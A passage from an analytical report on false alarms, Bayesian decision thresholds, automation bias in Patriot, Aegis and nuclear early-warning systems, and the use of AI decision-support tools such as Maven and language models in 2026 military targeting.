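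A captain can also go wrong by being vague about what p measures. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors count an outcome twice if they use it both to define a disease and to measure the harm the disease does. A captain can make a similar mistake, because an F-14 might not attack, and might miss if it did. If p is the probability that the aircraft is an F-14, he has to reduce M to allow for this. If p is the probability that the aircraft will hit the ship unless he fires, he can use the full damage for M, but p is then much lower. Combining the higher probability with the full damage makes firing look more justified than it is.

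### What waiting is worth

A captain can often wait before deciding. Waiting is worthwhile if useful evidence will arrive before the deadline and the delay does not do too much harm.

Suppose p is 20 percent and M is ten times F. Firing immediately has an expected loss of 0.8F and never firing has an expected loss of 2F, so firing is better. But suppose a ten-second check would show whether the attack is real, and that 5 percent of real attacks would succeed because of the delay. The expected loss from checking first is 0.2 × 0.05 × 10F, or 0.1F, an eighth of the loss from firing immediately. Checking remains better unless the delay would let more than 40 percent of real attacks succeed, though a less reliable check would be worth less.

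A check is useful only if its result could change the decision, which is why the Soviet ground radars didn't help in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm. Waiting also keeps both options open. This matters most for nuclear missiles because they can't be recalled after launch, as noted by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of an analyst who must decide whether to raise an alert now or wait for more signals, and applies it to the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American listening stations had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, which had stopped using their radios. Some analysts reported no sign of the fleet leaving home waters. The model instead treats each half-day of silence as evidence of where the carriers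 were. Silence was likely if they were at home or crossing the open ocean, but unlikely if they were near Japan's Pacific island territories, where analysts expected a lot of radio traffic.

The model began with a probability of about 10 percent that the carriers' next target was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and 86 percent that it was Manila Bay. As the silence continued, Manila became less likely and Oahu more so. The model recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though the probability of an attack there within the next week was still well below 2.5 percent. It did so because Blum and Paté-Cornell had assumed that a missed attack would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, which puts the threshold for an alert at about one in 100,000. The model did not recommend an alert earlier because one was needed only two days before an attack, and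 raising it earlier would have added to the burden without helping.

This illustrates well how a low probability can justify a minor precaution, but it is not evidence that the model would have worked in 1941. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the costs themselves, knew how the story ended, and admit that the date of the alert is sensitive to their assumptions. They also assumed that an attack would come eventually, so an alert could be premature but never entirely false. That assumption was reasonable for December 1941, when American commanders thought war was inevitable, but it does not suit a nuclear alarm, where there may be no attack at all.

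### Several reports from one source

If two reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior odds of a missile attack are 1 to 1,000,000, and that each sensor's report is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. After one report, the odds are still only 1 to 1,000. A second independent report makes them even, and a third makes them 1,000 to 1.

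If all three reports repeat data from one sensor, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. The likelihood ratio for the second report is its probability given the first report and a real attack, divided by its probability given the first report and no attack. A report that only repeats the first would follow it in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Many reports are only partly independent. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. If a false track on one battery's screen had a 50 percent chance of also appearing on the other's, and a real missile had a 99 percent chance, the second battery's report would roughly double the odds that the missile was real. A crew that mistook the report for independent confirmation might multiply those odds by thousands.

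Blum and Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as a single source whose reliability is uncertain. When a new signal changes their estimate of that reliability, they revise the weight of everything the source reported before. The crew of *Vincennes* would have needed to do this with the military IFF code. Doubt about that one reply should also have weakened their confidence in the F-14 label on the large screen and their expectation of a descent.

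American nuclear warning may once have had a similar weakness. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning general assessments of whether an attack was likely, and that any two were enough for high confidence. If a crisis had already made an attack seem likely, one false alarm from the satellites or radars could therefore have been enough for high confidence.

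A crisis between two countries should raise the prior odds of an attack, but it would rarely multiply them by as much as an independent radar detection of a missile would.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often false alarms might lead to war. Marsh (1985) modelled the American early-warning system in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data on false alarms to study a long crisis in which both superpowers were ready to launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of such crises. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so the figure is not an annual risk.

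Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual risk of war between the United States and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to war. In simplified form, the model multiplies the rate of serious false alarms by the probability that one reaches a leader and the probability that the leader then launches. It then adds the results for different kinds of alarm, in calm periods and in crises.

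For the alarm rates, they used American records from 1977 to 1983. Each year there were between 43 and 255 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. They put the most likely chance of a U.S.–Russian crisis at 2 percent a year and assumed it would last 13 to 30 days. They also assumed that Russia's warning system worked much like the American one, and that alarm rates had not changed since 1983.

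The model had to include the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, although no leader ever has. Barrett and colleagues began with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, and updated it with the cases in which a leader considered launching but didn't. They knew of only one, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Updating on that case gives an average probability of one in three that a leader would launch in the next one. That estimate mostly reflects the lack of data rather than how leaders behave.

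The average estimate was 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never launch during a calm period lowered the average to 1 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent. The second range spans a factor of 5,000, so the average alone is not very informative.

History does not narrow the range much. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war would justify rejecting only estimates above about 8 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, the chance of going 37 years without one would still be 47 percent.

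The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have longer to wait for an alarm to prove false. The model assumes that the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time to resolve one. If y were five minutes, 37 percent of alarms would remain unresolved after five minutes, but only 5 percent after 15. Barrett and colleagues concede that they chose this formula for mathematical reasons and had little data to test it against.

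### When the prior is a guess

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the base rate of an event that has never happened. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford paper on American nuclear warning, acknowledges that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" with so little evidence. *WHAT ARE THE ODDS* (2018) applies Bayes' theorem to three routes to nuclear war and finds the combined probability quite high, but its priors are assumed, and a more optimistic analyst could choose others.

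Historical data help only a little in estimating the chance of a surprise nuclear attack. In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe used records of wars since 1816 to estimate an 8.8 percent chance each year of an attack on NATO. Spread evenly over the year, that is about one in 400,000 for any 15-minute period. But the estimate covers wars of every kind, most of them fought before nuclear weapons existed, and a surprise nuclear attack is presumably much rarer.

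Standley and colleagues combine Bayes' theorem and the action threshold into one test of whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The likelihood ratio must be greater than F/M divided by the prior odds. If F is 100 times M and the prior odds are 1 to 400,000, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 40 million. A warning system that detected every attack would then have to go more than 1,100 years between false alarms before a country should launch on its alarm alone. If the true prior odds were 100 times higher, the system would still have to go 11 years. Oko raised its false alarm within two years of entering service, so the case against launching on that alarm alone does not depend on knowing the prior exactly.

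The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, because engineers can measure only the faults they have thought of. Sunlight on high clouds was a fault they had missed. Suppose engineers claim a false-alarm rate of one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have missed a fault that makes the true rate one in 100. The rate to use is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed rate.

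The guess can matter a great deal to a ship's captain. If his threshold is 9 percent and he can say only that the probability of an attack is between 5 and 30 percent, he cannot use the rule to decide whether to fire. Because that range includes his threshold, another piece of evidence could change the decision, so checking an altitude readout is well worth the few seconds it takes.

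## Why operators accept or reject a machine's judgement

In 2003 one Patriot crew believed a false label that identified the Tornado as a missile, and shot the aircraft down. Less than two weeks later, another crew rejected 15 false missile labels at once. Psychologists have studied such choices since the early 1990s, usually by giving students or pilots a simulated task and an aid that sometimes fails. They know a good deal about the errors people make with automated aids, but less about how to prevent them.

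### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Operators make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt despite available evidence that contradicts it, for example by firing at a target the system labels a missile when its readout shows an airliner's speed. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, for example by overlooking a drone on the screen because no alarm sounded.

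*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew eight simulated flights at a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that told them when to respond. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, gave no instruction for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

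| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the six events the aid did not flag | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

If all mistakes are equally serious, the students with the aid did better overall. They handled about 11 more routine events correctly than the students without it, but about six fewer of the events where the aid failed. If a mistake during one of the aid's failures were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a missed routine event, they would have done better without the aid. In air defence the aid could help or harm overall, because a "routine event" might be a real missile and a wrong instruction might be to fire at a friendly jet.

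The students underestimated the aid's overall reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They guessed that it caught about 81 percent of events, when it actually caught 94 percent. Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, although Skitka's summary of the correlations states the reverse. Students who felt they could shift responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

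Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments like this one and explained the errors mainly by attention. People with several tasks have to neglect something, and an aid that is usually right seems safe to neglect. In the reviewed experiments, both experts and novices became complacent in this way when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention, and simple practice did not prevent it. The crew of *Vincennes* also had competing demands on their attention, because they were tracking an aircraft during a gunfight.

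Making an aid more accurate can make its remaining failures harder to catch. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera concluded in a 2016 review that people more often missed an aid's failures when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate aid may still be worth having because it fails less often, but its operators will be less ready for the failures that remain.

Expertise helps operators resist a machine's wrong judgement, but not enough to rely on. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator. The pilots shut the engine down although their other instruments showed no fire, and about two-thirds later remembered a confirming sign that had not been there. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When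 the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time and the most experienced about 82 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent for the least experienced and 45 percent for the most experienced.

### Ignoring a good aid

People can also rely on a machine too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". They trace disuse mainly to false alarms, which designers often cause by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is. They call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering what that leaves the operator to do. Hawley's team made the same complaint about Patriot.

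The psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues found in the 1990s that many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have proved true. If 60 percent have been real, they respond to roughly 60 percent. This is usually a mistake. Unless they have other evidence about which alarms are real, they should respond to all of them if a 60 percent chance of a real threat justifies acting, and to none if it doesn't.

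False alarms do not always lead people to ignore later ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied conflict alerts, which warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close, at several American centres. Nearly half the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of them. A controller can see both aircraft on the screen and often understands why the alert sounded. The Patriot crews in Kuwait had no such explanation when their system reported missiles that did not exist.

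### Retargeting a Tomahawk in flight

In military decisions, operators face these problems under a deadline. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied one such decision for the U.S. Navy, which was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared during a strike, as many as 128 missiles might be in the air, and an operator would have to choose one that had enough fuel, carried the right warhead and was not needed more urgently elsewhere.

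Experimenters gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training and then a printed table of missiles and targets. In one trial the table showed only data, such as the minutes left to redirect each missile. In the other it also ranked three candidate missiles, using a shaded circle beside each. The experimenters gave half the students intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top recommendation wrong.

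The students chose significantly faster with the recommendations but were not significantly more accurate overall. They chose wrongly more often when the recommendation was wrong (p = 0.024; chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 40 times). However, the students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which weakens this as evidence of automation bias. A fairer test would give other students the same intelligence without any recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their result does not prove what caused the mistakes.

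They still removed the ranking from the next version of the design. The computer would find the missiles that could reach the target, because searching through 128 by hand would overwhelm an operator, but the operator would choose among them without advice. This division of work can be described using a ten-level scale of automation that engineers have used since the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help with a decision, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is close to level 5, at which the computer acts if a person approves. Its automatic mode is closer to level 6, at which a person has a limited time to veto. A system can be at a high level for one step and a low level for another, so calling a whole weapon "automatic" or "human-controlled" gives little information about where a person can catch a mistake.

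### Identifying aircraft with advice from AI

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wing's taper, the wingtip's shape and the tail's shape, then classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some pictures hid part of the aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

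How much people relied on the advice varied with their knowledge of AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to AI advice. People who knew a little were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident.

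Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and performance during practice.

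The result is encouraging for armies, but military training may not have produced it. The cadets classified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, while the civilians managed 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but each score was based on only five aircraft. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common, and most of the civilians were not American.

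Kahn and her co-authors suggest that the cadets' education in AI may have helped. However, after they accounted for the other differences, a participant's knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding may be consistent with the nine-country result, because a statistical model that tests for a steady rise or fall can miss a curve, and the new sample was much smaller. Still, it leaves little direct evidence that teaching cadets about AI made the difference.

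Kahn and her co-authors report that cadets and civilians each rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is probably much too high. They write that they kept only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their totals of 516 and 1,592 are almost exactly what one would expect without that filter. If the filter was not applied, a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and so had nothing to change, would count as having rejected the advice.

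The experiment also cannot show how much time pressure matters, because everyone did the main task under a deadline and the harder rounds differed in other ways too. The cadets did not face anything like the fear of an incoming missile. Other recent work with military participants has mostly measured attitudes. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that cadets trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about how much oversight it needed. A cadet who favours strict oversight in a survey might still accept a wrong label when tired.

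### What the Navy tried after *Vincennes*

The shootdown of Flight 655 led the Navy to fund one of the largest efforts to improve decisions of this kind. The programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), began in 1990 and ran for most of the decade. Researchers in San Diego worked on displays, and psychologists in Orlando worked on training.

The San Diego group built a prototype display for a ship's captain and his tactical action officer. One panel plotted a track's altitude and distance as a line, so they could see whether an aircraft was climbing without comparing two numbers from memory. Another listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being hostile, and what an officer would have to assume to explain away the evidence that did not fit. Aboard *Vincennes*, such a panel might have shown the civil code and the steady climb next to the one military reply. The display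 also showed which defensive actions were due and when.

Experienced officers fought simulated engagements near a crowded coast, with and without the prototype. With it, they noticed more of the important contacts, took more of the appropriate defensive actions in time and spent less of their conversation asking each other for basic facts about tracks. The trials were small, and no simulator can reproduce the fear of being hit. The display also relied on the ship's own data, so it would have helped with a misread altitude but much less with a false track of the kind Patriot produced in 2003, which would have appeared as a convincing line.

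In Orlando and elsewhere, researchers trained teams to pass on information without being asked, and trained leaders to give short, regular summaries of what they thought was happening. An officer who hears his captain's summary may notice if it is wrong. Teams with this training did better in simulated battles than those without it. Crews also learned to review their own mistakes after an exercise instead of listening to an instructor list them.

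Another course, by Marvin Cohen and his colleagues, dealt more directly with the expectation that had misled the crew of *Vincennes*. Officers learned to treat an identification as a story and look for facts it did not explain. They then imagined that an infallible source had told them the story was false, and had to work out how that could be. Officers who took the course considered more conflicting evidence and came up with more alternative explanations. The method takes time, so Cohen's group also taught officers to ask first whether they had enough.

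Good results in a simulator did not guarantee that crews would behave this way decades later. The Navy found a lack of "forceful backup" aboard *Gettysburg* in 2024, much the same weakness that the TADMUS team training had tried to correct. Crews need to practise these skills with the people who will be on the circuit, and *Gettysburg*'s crew had hardly done so.

### How the Army and the Navy divide the work

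*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that organisations can build automation bias into their training and procedures. It compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can engage targets automatically, and concludes that the Army's practice favoured the system while the Navy's favoured the human.

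Before 2003, Patriot crews learned to trust the software and mostly chose between two modes. An Aegis captain has finer control because he and his officers prepare sets of rules, called doctrine statements, that determine how the system treats tracks based on their speed, height, position and other characteristics. They can leave most engagements to people and allow automatic fire only against, for example, fast, low objects coming straight at the ship. The crew tests the rules before using them, and a switch in the control room can block the ship's missiles from firing.

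Writing these rules helps the crew understand what the system will do. An officer who had helped to write and test the rules for automatic fire would be less likely to repeat the Patriot tactical director's mistake of readying launchers without realising that they would fire. However, under the Navy's method a captain can write a bad rule, and he has to revise his rules when the threat changes.

The comparison is partly unfair to the Army, which had better reasons to automate. Patriot's hardest task is intercepting ballistic missiles, which may leave the crew little more than a minute to respond, and a battery has only a few soldiers in a cramped shelter. An Aegis cruiser has a captain, a large control-room team and usually a wider view of the surrounding airspace. The Army's reasons were better even if it automated more than was justified over Iraq, where there were few missiles and many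 friendly aircraft.

The Navy's record also does not show that its approach prevents such accidents. In December 2024, a month after the Center published its study, another Aegis cruiser, *Gettysburg*, shot down an American jet. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the downing of Flight 655 as a case where bias against automation caused harm, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later wrote that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner but the crew rejected this. Neither description fits Fogarty's evidence very well, because Aegis did not classify aircraft by type and the crew did not knowingly reject its data.

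The study makes a more convincing case for its more modest conclusion that human control cannot prevent every accident and that an organisation should review its procedures whenever a system's abilities change.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Autonomous weapons include those that an operator can watch and stop, such as Patriot in automatic mode.

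The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. What is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander may exercise the necessary judgement when deciding where and when to switch a system on and what to use it against.

The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear ways to turn functions on and off. The services must also train operators and commanders and keep that training up to date.

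The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. It exempts some weapons that an operator supervises, including those that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. This exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do, so the kind of weapon that killed the Tornado's crew does not need the extra review. The exemption has a practical justification, since such weapons have existed for decades and a crew under missile attack may have no alternative. The testing and training rules still apply to these weapons.

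By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI that calls on them to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft discussed by a United Nations expert group in May 2025 would have governments detect and correct automation bias "as much as possible". Neither text specifies how much time or evidence an operator needs to make a meaningful decision.

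### Who takes the blame

Critics of human-control rules argue that a person at the console can serve mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator is held responsible for a failure he had little power to prevent, while the designers and commanders who set up the system are not. Hawley makes a similar point when he complains about "a warm body" at the Patriot console.

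Tesla's driver-assistance software shows how this can happen outside the military. The driver has to supervise the car and usually bears responsibility for a crash. American safety regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part, but also concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who wrote after a test drive in 2016 that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

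The military cases only partly support the critics. An Army board wanted the Patriot tactical director reprimanded, but the American military disciplined nobody for the *Vincennes* or Patriot shootdowns. This protected both the operators and the people who had designed the displays and the training. In 2023, by contrast, an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the unit that had shot down the Ukrainian airliner to 13 years in prison. Many of the victims' families objected that the court had spared more senior officials.

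Automation can also weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argues that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid took over responsibility were more likely to follow its wrong instructions, although this does not show that the feeling caused the errors.

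There is a reasonable case for holding operators to account. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Students who had to answer for something else, such as their speed, did not improve. Accountability can therefore make people check more carefully, but only if they have something to check and time to do it, and operators will check less if an army punishes them for slow shots.

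Decisions made far above the operator can also turn a check into a formality. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated potential targets in Gaza, described officers approving its suggestions within seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports are probably wrong, and attribute Israel's use of the system to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the commanders' choice matters more than the officers' speed, and responsibility for mistaken targets lies with the commanders.

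### How well the usual remedies work

Training people about false alarms has better evidence behind it than most remedies, but its effect is limited. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students used the same kind of aid. She told some that they could verify its instructions and others that they must. She taught a third group about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.8, the second 3.3 and the third 2.6. Only the training on bias made a significant difference, and it did not reduce omission errors.

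Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, because students who had heard the briefing still followed over 40 percent of the wrong instructions. Experience of failures may work better than a warning about them. Elin Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still accepted a wrong diagnosis. This favours training Patriot crews with realistic false tracks over lecturing them on the 2003 shootdowns.

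Showing operators the raw data is necessary but often not enough. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, knew that the gauges were accurate, and followed the aid's wrong instructions anyway. The TADMUS display was more promising because it arranged the data so that an officer could see a contradiction at a glance. Patriot's designers could have done something similar by showing a track's speed next to its missile symbol instead of behind a tab.

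A more drastic option is to show the data without any recommendation. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given correct advice performed better than those without an aid, but pilots given wrong advice performed worse. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred displays that describe the situation over displays that tell the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Cummings and Guerlain followed that reasoning for the Tomahawk. Operators decide more slowly without a recommendation, which may be acceptable when they are choosing a missile for a new target but may not be when a crew faces a short-range rocket.

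The evidence on stating confidence is harder to interpret. In the West Point experiment, participants learned either that their adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when testing was unfinished. For civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust.

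The researchers had made the accuracy of the advice random, so the well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more likely to be right. The cadets were sensible to pay attention to testing, but they could learn nothing from the label about the aircraft in front of them. The same would have been true of an officer who gave extra weight to Oko's "highest" reliability rating. A stated confidence level helps only if engineers have compared it with real outcomes, and for rare events such as missile attacks they have few outcomes to compare. Even then, it applies only to the conditions under which they tested the system, which may not include high clouds at the equinox or dozens of radars operating close together.

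Requiring a second opinion has helped less than one might expect. Half of the crews in Skitka's larger experiment were pairs, and they made as many errors as students working alone. One reason may be that the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. But Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in teams, and a parallel NASA study found that it persisted in two-person crews of pilots. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction in Skitka's experiment did not help either. Tesla drivers have also ignored prompts, including the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot.

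In these experiments, both people watched the same screen, so they are a poor test of a second opinion based on different evidence. American officers had different evidence in 1979, when they compared NORAD's display with data that came directly from the sensors. A colleague at the next console is more likely to catch a misread number than a false track, because both operators see the same track. The colleague also has to speak up and be heard. The officer aboard *Vincennes* who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner only partly succeeded in doing so.

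## Advice from AI systems in urgent decisions

A Patriot operator sees a symbol on a screen and decides whether it is accurate. In 2026 commanders also get advice from AI decision-support systems, which search large datasets, suggest targets and compare ways of attacking them. Some of these systems include large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and give reasons in ordinary language. A language model makes different kinds of mistakes from a radar, and it can generate convincing arguments for those mistakes.

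### What these systems do in 2026

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which American forces reportedly used in the 2026 war against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The data company Palantir is now its main contractor. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven combines satellite imagery and other sensor data with information on enemy troops and deployments. It identifies possible targets, determines which forces could attack them and gives a commander a set of options.

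Official statements confirm only part of this. A spokesman for U.S. Central Command told Manson (2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*) that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis. He would not name the tools, but anonymous sources told Manson that they included Maven and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). There is good evidence that AI helped American forces sift data for the campaign, but weaker evidence about which model did what.

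It is harder to establish how long people took to review the results. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and settled after three weeks into a pace of 300 to 500 a day. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson has since said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also described an Army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and nobody measured how long his reviews took.

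The number of strikes is a poor measure of the care taken over each one, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. The number of reviewers matters more. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If twenty people, each working a 12-hour shift, had to review 5,000 targets a day, they would have just under three minutes for each target. No source reports that combination, but it shows how a force could keep its promise that humans make the decisions while giving them very little time to do so.

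At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They are most worried by the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, which killed 175 people by TRT World's count. A preliminary inquiry reportedly found that officers had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence. A wall had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. One academic said he could not rule out an AI error, but this is a suspicion, and the inquiry's reported findings would explain the strike without any AI involvement.

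### Fixed criteria and open-ended judgement

Engineers wrote the criteria that Patriot used to label the Tornado as a missile, so investigators could examine them afterwards and recommend changes. A language model's answer depends instead on the whole request and on billions of numbers adjusted in training, so investigators usually can't trace a mistake to a particular rule. Developers can retrain the model or give it new instructions, but they then have to test it widely to find out what else has changed.

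This flexibility is also the main reason to use a language model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models can process more data than people can, and faster, especially data that does not fit neatly into a table. Patriot's software could not have read an intelligence report or a message about a returning aircraft. A language model could read both and might detect that they conflicted with the radar label.

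Commanders can also ask a language model what they should do, but a recommendation combines the probability of a threat with the harm each mistake would cause, and an officer needs to keep these separate. A model may recommend firing because it rated the threat as likely, or because it rated the threat as unlikely but the harm from missing a real one as enormous. A commander might accept the first judgement and reject the second, but he cannot tell from the recommendation alone which one led to it.

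### Error rates that change with the question

Engineers can estimate how often a radar system mislabels aircraft by testing it on many tracks. The estimate may be wrong in new conditions, as it probably was when dozens of Patriot radars operated close together. For a language model, just rewording the question can make such an estimate wrong.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and sometimes added sentences about a threat to its survival and the option of a nuclear strike. They asked every question five times, shuffled the answer choices each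 time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Most of the nuclear answers were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 2 percent of the time. The state mattered more than the added sentences, which raised the nuclear rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. Some of the variation between states may be sensible, since their real policies differ, and the models' reasons often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But this does not justify different answers to an identical question. A setting that makes a model's output partly random caused some of that inconsistency. A user could lower it to get more consistent answers, but they would not necessarily be better.

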